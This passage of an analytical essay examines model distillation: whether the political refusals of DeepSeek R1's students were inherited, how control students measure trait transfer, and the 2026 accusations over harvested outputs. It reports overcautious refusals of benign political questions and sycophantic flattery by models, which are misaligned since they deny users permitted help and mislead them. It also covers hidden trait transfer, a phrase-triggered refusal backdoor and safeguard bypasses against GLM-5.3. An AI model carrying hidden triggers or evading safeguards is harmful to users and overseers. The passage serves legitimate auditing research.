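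So the students probably refuse under some prompt formats, but the rate is uncertain. None of these tests compares Qwen and Llama students on the same prompts in a format that lets them skip reasoning, and none includes a control student.

### Other ways the refusals could have arisen

A student's refusals might have come from its base model instead of R1. Rager and colleagues' comparison makes this unlikely for the large Llama student, but the Qwen students are harder to judge. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), human reviewers read 32 Chinese-language replies from each of several models. They classed 94 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's replies as propaganda, compared with 78 percent for R1's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and 9 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. This suggests that a Qwen model can repeat official positions without being trained on R1's outputs.

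That student, however, started from a different model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) identifies its base as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math-focused counterpart of the model Frank tested. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives some reason to think the two models differ. Its researchers trained a raw Qwen2.5 model to match the chat version's internal activations on harmless text. The match held on other subjects but failed on sensitive Chinese topics, which suggests that Alibaba's later training introduced the sensitivity. The political prompts still need to be run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself.

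R1's training text could also have contained explicit refusals, which would explain the students' refusals without any hidden signal. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen chat model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With 30 such answers, the model refused or deflected 95.5 percent of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, the rate was 82 percent, and it rose to 98.5 percent when a fixed refusal replaced those ten answers. DeepSeek trained its students on roughly 800,000 samples, so a small fraction of political answers could have had a large effect.

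A third possibility is that R1 and Qwen learned from a common source, either the same web pages or the same older model. Both developers also work under Chinese rules that, as CrowdStrike points out, require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes an internal feature linked to Chinese government positions in both an R1 model and Qwen3, so finding such a feature in a student would not show which company's training put it there.

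Almost any fine-tuning changes what a model refuses. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) compared small models distilled from a teacher with copies of the same models fine-tuned on human-written answers to the same prompts. The test questions invited stereotyped answers, and the right response was to decline. The distilled models kept fewer of the original model's refusals than the copies did, but only by a few percentage points, and only where the original refused reliably. But general fine-tuning is a weak explanation for an *increase* in refusals confined to Chinese politics.

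The skipped reasoning is the best clue that the refusals came from R1's text. R1 tends to leave its reasoning block empty on political questions. The original Llama and Qwen2.5 models don't write a separate reasoning block, so they didn't already have this tendency. The clue is not conclusive, because a student that learned to reason from another teacher might also fall back on its base model's direct answers when a subject is unfamiliar.

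### Separating the explanations

A control student can settle the matter. Here that would be a copy of the same base model, trained on answers to the same prompts from another reasoning model that does answer political questions. The effect credited to R1 is

refusal rate of R1's student − refusal rate of the other teacher's student.

Training a second pair without any political prompts shows whether the effect depends on political answers in the training text. Here is an invented example:

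| Model | Refuses political test questions |
|---|---|
| Base model | 4% |
| R1's student | 34% |
| Other teacher's student, same prompts | 10% |
| R1's student, political prompts removed | 12% |
| Other teacher's student, political prompts removed | 11% |

The student trained on R1's outputs refuses 30 percentage points more often than the base model. The student trained on the other teacher's outputs refuses 6 points more often than the base model, so 24 points of the increase are due to using R1 as the teacher. When political prompts are left out of the training data, the difference between the two students shrinks to 1 point. Nearly all of the 24 points therefore came from R1's answers to political questions, not from a hidden signal in its mathematics or code.

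Anything the two students share cancels out, including what the base model learned from the web. The design doesn't show where R1 got the trait. If R1 had learned it from a third model, R1's text would still have caused the student's refusals.

The calculation also needs error bars. With 200 test questions per model, the 24-point difference has a 95 percent interval of roughly 16 to 32 points, and the 1-point difference is indistinguishable from zero. Those intervals don't include variation between training runs, so each student should be trained several times. Each question should also be asked more than once, because in Rath's experiments, sampling the same untrained model again changed as many as 27 percent of its refusals into stereotyped answers.

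König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, used a cleaner version of this comparison. They weakened a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests by altering its activations, then collected its answers to 1,000 harmless prompts. The control student learned from the unaltered model's answers to the same prompts. They divided the difference between the students by the difference between the teachers:

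τ = (student − control student) / (altered teacher − unaltered teacher).

A τ of 0 means that the student acquired none of the teacher's change, and 1 means that it acquired all of it. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5 teacher gave unsafe answers to 92 percent of harmful requests, up from 4 percent. Its student did so for 60 percent and the control for 6 percent, so τ = (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) ≈ 0.61. For Llama 2, τ was 0.32. When a milder alteration brought the Llama teacher to 45 percent, its student reached only 5 percent, compared with 2 percent for the control. A student can therefore acquire very little of a moderate trait in its teacher.

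A similar control teacher may already exist for R1. Perplexity, an AI search company, trained a version of R1 called R1-1776 to answer political questions, and Naseh and colleagues found no refusals or stock statements in its replies to their 10,030 prompts. Comparing students of R1 with students of R1-1776 would hold most of the teacher's style constant, although Perplexity's extra training may have changed other things.

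### When the student acquires a neighboring trait

The invented example assumes that the student copies the same trait that the teacher has. Zhao and Zhong measured how often that assumption fails. In their trait-transfer matrix, each row is a teacher's trait z and each column is an answer z′ that the student might give. The entry is

SL(z, z′) = average over questions of ln[p_student(z′) / p_base(z′)],

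so a positive number means that training on the z teacher's outputs made z′ more likely. The diagonal contains the cases that most experiments report, such as a green-loving teacher making a student favor green.

In 678 of 900 combinations of teacher and experimental setting, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 508 of those, that trait came from the same group, such as another shade of red. Relative to a control student, a student of a teacher that loved vermilion gained 10.89 for "red" and only 0.16 for "vermilion". This means "red" became about 50,000 times more likely and "vermilion" 17 percent more likely.

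The matrix also shows changes that have little to do with the particular teacher. Early in training, "blue" became less likely in the students of 29 of the 30 color-loving teachers. Without a control student, an auditor could mistake such a shared change for inheritance. In all of these experiments, teacher and student shared a base model, so the results don't show how far traits spread between models with different bases.

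Refusals can broaden similarly. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) describes a teacher that refused when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. Three Qwen students still refused 95 to 97 percent of prompts with that phrase, but their refusals on ordinary control sentences rose from 45 to 56 percent. A student of R1 might respond cautiously to all political topics, or repeat official positions without refusing. The auditor should list these related traits before testing and measure each one in the control students too.

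### Similar models without a common teacher

Similar refusals are weak evidence of descent because models from different companies often behave alike. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found propaganda in 6.83 percent of R1's 1,200 answers in simplified Chinese and 4.83 percent of o3-mini-high's. In English, both rates were below 0.2 percent. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Llama 3.1, like R1, refuses political content that has negligible malicious intent.

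Amazon's Nova is a more awkward case in Frank's survey, which compared how often models censored questions about China and closely matched questions about Western countries. Nova had a gap of 38 points, while DeepSeek V3.1's was between 10 and 20. An auditor who inferred descent from this trait would be more confident that Nova had a Chinese teacher than that DeepSeek's own model did. Frank suggests that Nova's training data might explain the gap, but the cause is unknown.

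The same survey shows how easily a small test can make models look similar. With eight prompts per condition, the gap was 88 points for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 75 for an earlier DeepSeek V3. With 32 prompts, the gaps were 9 and −3.

These measurements cover only political answers, but models also converge on general habits, such as the sycophancy Parikh found in nearly every model. A threshold for "too similar to be a coincidence" should therefore be based on many unrelated models, including some from the same country and some trained for the same purpose.

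### What an outsider can reconstruct

An outsider can measure the base models of DeepSeek's students and train new students on R1's answers, but doesn't have the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used. Training on R1's answers to other prompts would show how R1's text can affect a student, but the result could depend heavily on a few political answers, as in the Taiwan experiment. An outsider who doesn't know whether DeepSeek's data contained such answers can't reliably estimate how much of the students' behavior those answers caused.

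It is a more serious obstacle if the base model is secret, because the auditor can't tell how often it refused before distillation. A substitute base model may behave differently from the start, or may pick up hidden signals in the teacher's outputs less easily.

An auditor can still show that a model has the trait without showing where it came from. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) kept a request the same and changed only its political target. It showed that refusals followed political lines, but did not claim to know how the models acquired them. The auditor should run such tests on the version that customers use, because compression can change what a model refuses. Rager and colleagues found that compressing a 70-billion-parameter R1-1776 model to 8-bit numbers brought back refusals on ten groups of topics that the uncompressed version discussed.

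The flattering assistant's base model and training prompts are probably both secret. An outsider could show that the assistant flatters and perhaps that its style matches the rival's, but could not calculate how much of the flattery came from the rival's replies. The assistant's developer could train the control student, and an investigator with legal powers could ask for that experiment instead of the weights.

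## The distillation accusations of 2026: evidence from account logs

In 2026, American AI companies searched their own account logs and accused Chinese developers of collecting model outputs without permission. The rival in the flattery dispute would have the same kind of logs.

### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, or 1 percent, to DeepSeek. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven China-based labs, including Alibaba, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

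The NSA, CISA and FBI made broader allegations the same month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and named models that the companies had allegedly trained on those tokens.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and 15,000 suspicious users by July 28. The company linked a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot but wasn't sure that all the activity was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI published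 no technical evidence for the link.

The most specific reply concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop it. According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Moonshot employee Randy Xia answered that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. The short gap is a good argument against Fable's text having shaped most of K3's training, but it doesn't rule out a short round of fine-tuning near the end. K3's release date also limits OpenAI's accusation, because text collected on July 24 or later came too late to train the version released on July 15.

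China's government rejected the claim about K3 and said the country's AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes researchers who saw no evidence of distillation, some of whom credited K3's own technical innovations. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, questions how much distillation contributes to the threat. The accusers also have an interest in the answer, since Anthropic and OpenAI both cite distillation when arguing for export controls.

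### What the logs can establish

Anthropic published the most detail about its evidence. Each item has a possible innocent explanation:

| Evidence in the logs | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of exchanges | Somebody collected a lot of text | Heavy use in a product, or resale to other customers |
| Shared payment methods and synchronized traffic | One operator ran many accounts | The operator was a reseller |
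| Request metadata matching public profiles of senior Moonshot staff | Moonshot was involved | Staff used Claude for everyday work |
| Tens of thousands of variations on one prompt | The operator wanted training material | A large evaluation of Claude |
| Nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours | The operator wanted the newest model's skills | Ordinary customers also upgrade quickly |

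Together, these items make the innocent explanations much less likely, and the evidence that labs collected Claude's outputs on a large scale looks fairly strong. The exact counts are less certain because Anthropic says some of the accounts also carried unrelated customers' requests. OpenAI's case depends more on the content of the prompts than on volume, since 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts, an average of only four each.

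Anthropic describes its attributions as "high confidence" but gives no error rate for them. It does report a false positive rate below 0.1 percent for the classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's October account of its defenses. That rate doesn't measure how often Anthropic would name the wrong company.

The prompts also suggest how the labs meant to use Claude. Some asked for replies to train on. Others apparently asked for tasks for a student model to practice on, or had Claude grade answers against a rubric. If a student learns only from Claude's grades, none of Claude's sentences enter its training data, so a watermark or membership test can't detect Claude's influence. But a teacher can pass on habits through scores alone, as the planted preference for "So" over "Therefore" showed.

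DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, a model trained on Claude's answers could learn to deflect political questions, even though Claude doesn't normally do so. An auditor who compared that model only with Claude's ordinary behavior would find no shared trait, and would need the logged prompts to recognize where the deflection came from.

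### Did anyone train on the outputs?

The agencies' advisory contains the most direct claims about training. It names Claude Fable 5 as a teacher of Kimi K3 and GPT-4o as a teacher of Kimi K2, but it does not describe a test of the finished student model for either pair.

The agencies also write that DeepSeek used 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the release dates don't fit that account. R1 came out in January 2025, before GPT-5 and every Claude, Gemini and Grok model on the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the stated period had ended. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but they don't say which models were used to train which version. Without that information, an auditor couldn't use the list to choose a reference model from before the alleged distillation.

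Anthropic's best evidence of training on the outputs is the timing of MiniMax's campaign. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and says the activity fit the company's public product roadmap. This makes training on the outputs plausible. The natural next step would be to compare the released model with its predecessor, but Anthropic's statement doesn't describe such a comparison.

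The students that both American companies have tested are ones they trained themselves. 许 reports that a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, compared with 71.8 percent for one trained on summaries. OpenAI did a similar experiment for *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on the experiment, describes two students with the same base model. The one trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks than the one trained on summaries and final answers.

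These experiments show why a developer would want the hidden reasoning, but they don't show that DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax trained on it. The main result in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) is early evidence suggesting that new defenses cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99 percent. This doesn't show that the companies trained on the reasoning either, because it measures only collection. A student model might need only the remaining data to pick up a recognizable style.

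Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a model released by one of the accused companies, Zhipu (also called Z.ai). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) covers what the model could do and how easily attackers could misuse it, but not whether it was trained on another model's outputs.

### Do copied models lose the original's safeguards?

The accusers' main safety argument is about traits that fail to pass from teacher to student. They have made it in several versions:

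- In February, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards".
- In October, it wrote that companies had in practice released distilled models without proportionally robust safeguards.
- In Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry group warned that copying capabilities without the matching safety measures "may lead to" powerful models that lack them.
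- Kratsios wrote in an April memorandum that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols", according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

A distilled model's safeguards may be weak because the teacher's safeguards failed to transfer, because the developer removed them, or because the developer never built any. Only the first is a finding about distillation, and GLM-5.3, the main public example, doesn't separate the three. Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. This is good evidence that GLM-5.3's protections are weak, but Z.ai had presented those protections as its own work. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*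 (2026), the company added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The result may therefore reflect Z.ai's safety training more than anything lost in distillation.

Distillation can't transfer some safeguards. Companies often screen requests with a separate classifier, which a student model doesn't acquire by imitating the main model's replies. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can also leave out such a classifier.

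Refusals are part of a model's behavior and can pass very easily to a student model if the training data include them. Training a Qwen model on just thirty of R1's stock answers about Taiwan made it refuse or deflect nearly every new question on the subject. If a developer collects only successful coding and reasoning answers, the student has few refusals to learn from, so its safety depends mostly on its base model and the developer's own training.

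Training on harmless answers also doesn't necessarily destroy the refusals a student already has. In the experiment by König and colleagues, the student of an unaltered Qwen teacher was almost as safe as the teacher. The October version of Anthropic's claim, which is about what companies have released, is therefore easier to defend than a general rule that distillation removes safeguards. The two companies could test the general rule cheaply by comparing refusals in the students they have already trained with refusals in copies of the same base models trained on another teacher's answers.

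Weak safeguards also aren't evidence that a model was distilled from Claude, because a model that never saw Claude's text would lack Claude's safeguards too.

### When a model gives another model's name

A model that introduces itself as ChatGPT or Claude may have been distilled from that assistant, as users often suspect, since some of the assistant's replies contain its name. But the model could also have learned the name from public text, because people post conversations with assistants on the web, quote them in articles and include them in public datasets. A model trained on that text learns which names tend to follow "I am an AI assistant called". If its developer hasn't taught it a name, or the system prompt doesn't supply one, it may complete the sentence with a famous name.

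Kun Li and colleagues studied such mistakes in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) and found identity confusion in about a quarter of 27 language models. After comparing the models' outputs, they attributed the confusion to hallucination rather than copying. That comparison is better at ruling out a renamed copy than some training on another model's text, because similar wording is a poor guide to which model's outputs were used in training.

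In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), Sunbowen Lee and colleagues treated contradictions about identity and replies resembling another model's as signs of distillation, and found them in most well-known models. But base models scored higher than chat-tuned ones, as one would expect if some of the contradictions come from web text and later training teaches the model its proper name.

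The name alone is therefore weak evidence. Its absence doesn't rule out distillation either, because a developer can delete or replace the teacher's name before training. The US agencies allege that MiniMax tried to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, respond as if it were a MiniMax product. Replies collected that way might contain MiniMax's name before any editing.

An auditor could get better evidence from the name by measuring its probability before and after the suspected training, under several system prompts, and comparing the change with changes for other famous names. If only "Claude" became much more likely, and the model's earlier checkpoint had no tendency to produce it, the change would be worth investigating.

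### What a model test could add

Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, which removes the main obstacle in the flattery dispute. Anthropic or OpenAI could download a Kimi or GLM model and run likelihood tests on it without its developer's help. They could also check whether the model predicts the logged replies better than fresh replies to the same prompts, and the large number of logged replies would help.

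Suppose a lab trained on a tenth of the replies it collected, and that training on a reply lowered its loss by just 0.02 standard deviations, about a ninth of the effect in the earlier example of dataset inference. The test statistic z ≈ f·d√(m/2) would then be

- 0.1 × 0.02 × √(13,000,000/2) ≈ 5.1 for MiniMax's exchanges,
- 2.6 for Moonshot's 3.4 million, and
- 0.5 for DeepSeek's 150,000.

Under these invented assumptions, the test would give strong evidence about MiniMax and none about DeepSeek. The real evidence would be weaker than the formula's result because many prompts were variations on one another, so their replies aren't independent.

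For such a test, the teacher's owner would have to keep more than account names and request counts:

- **The exact replies.** These include any reasoning the customer received, with the prompt, the time and the account.
- **The teacher as it was.** Without the original version and settings, the owner can't generate comparable fresh replies.
- **Every deliberate change.** The US agencies advise companies to alter their responses to suspected distillers subtly. If the owner doesn't log those changes, the fresh replies will differ from the served ones, and the test could accuse an innocent developer.
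- **Watermark keys.** The owner should record which model version used which key.
- **Known students and controls.** Companies that already train students on their own outputs could keep them for setting thresholds, along with students of other teachers.

An accuser who controls all the records could also choose only the logs that favor its case. This would be harder if the accuser deposited a dated, encrypted copy of the records with an independent party before the suspect model came out. The encryption would keep customers' conversations private until an investigator needed them.

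Showing that a model inherited a trait also requires a record of how each teacher version behaved while the suspect was collecting its replies. The rival in the flattery dispute may have updated its model many times since then. Unless it kept the old version or measured that version's flattery at the time, it could show that the assistant had trained on the replies but would not know whether that version flattered users.
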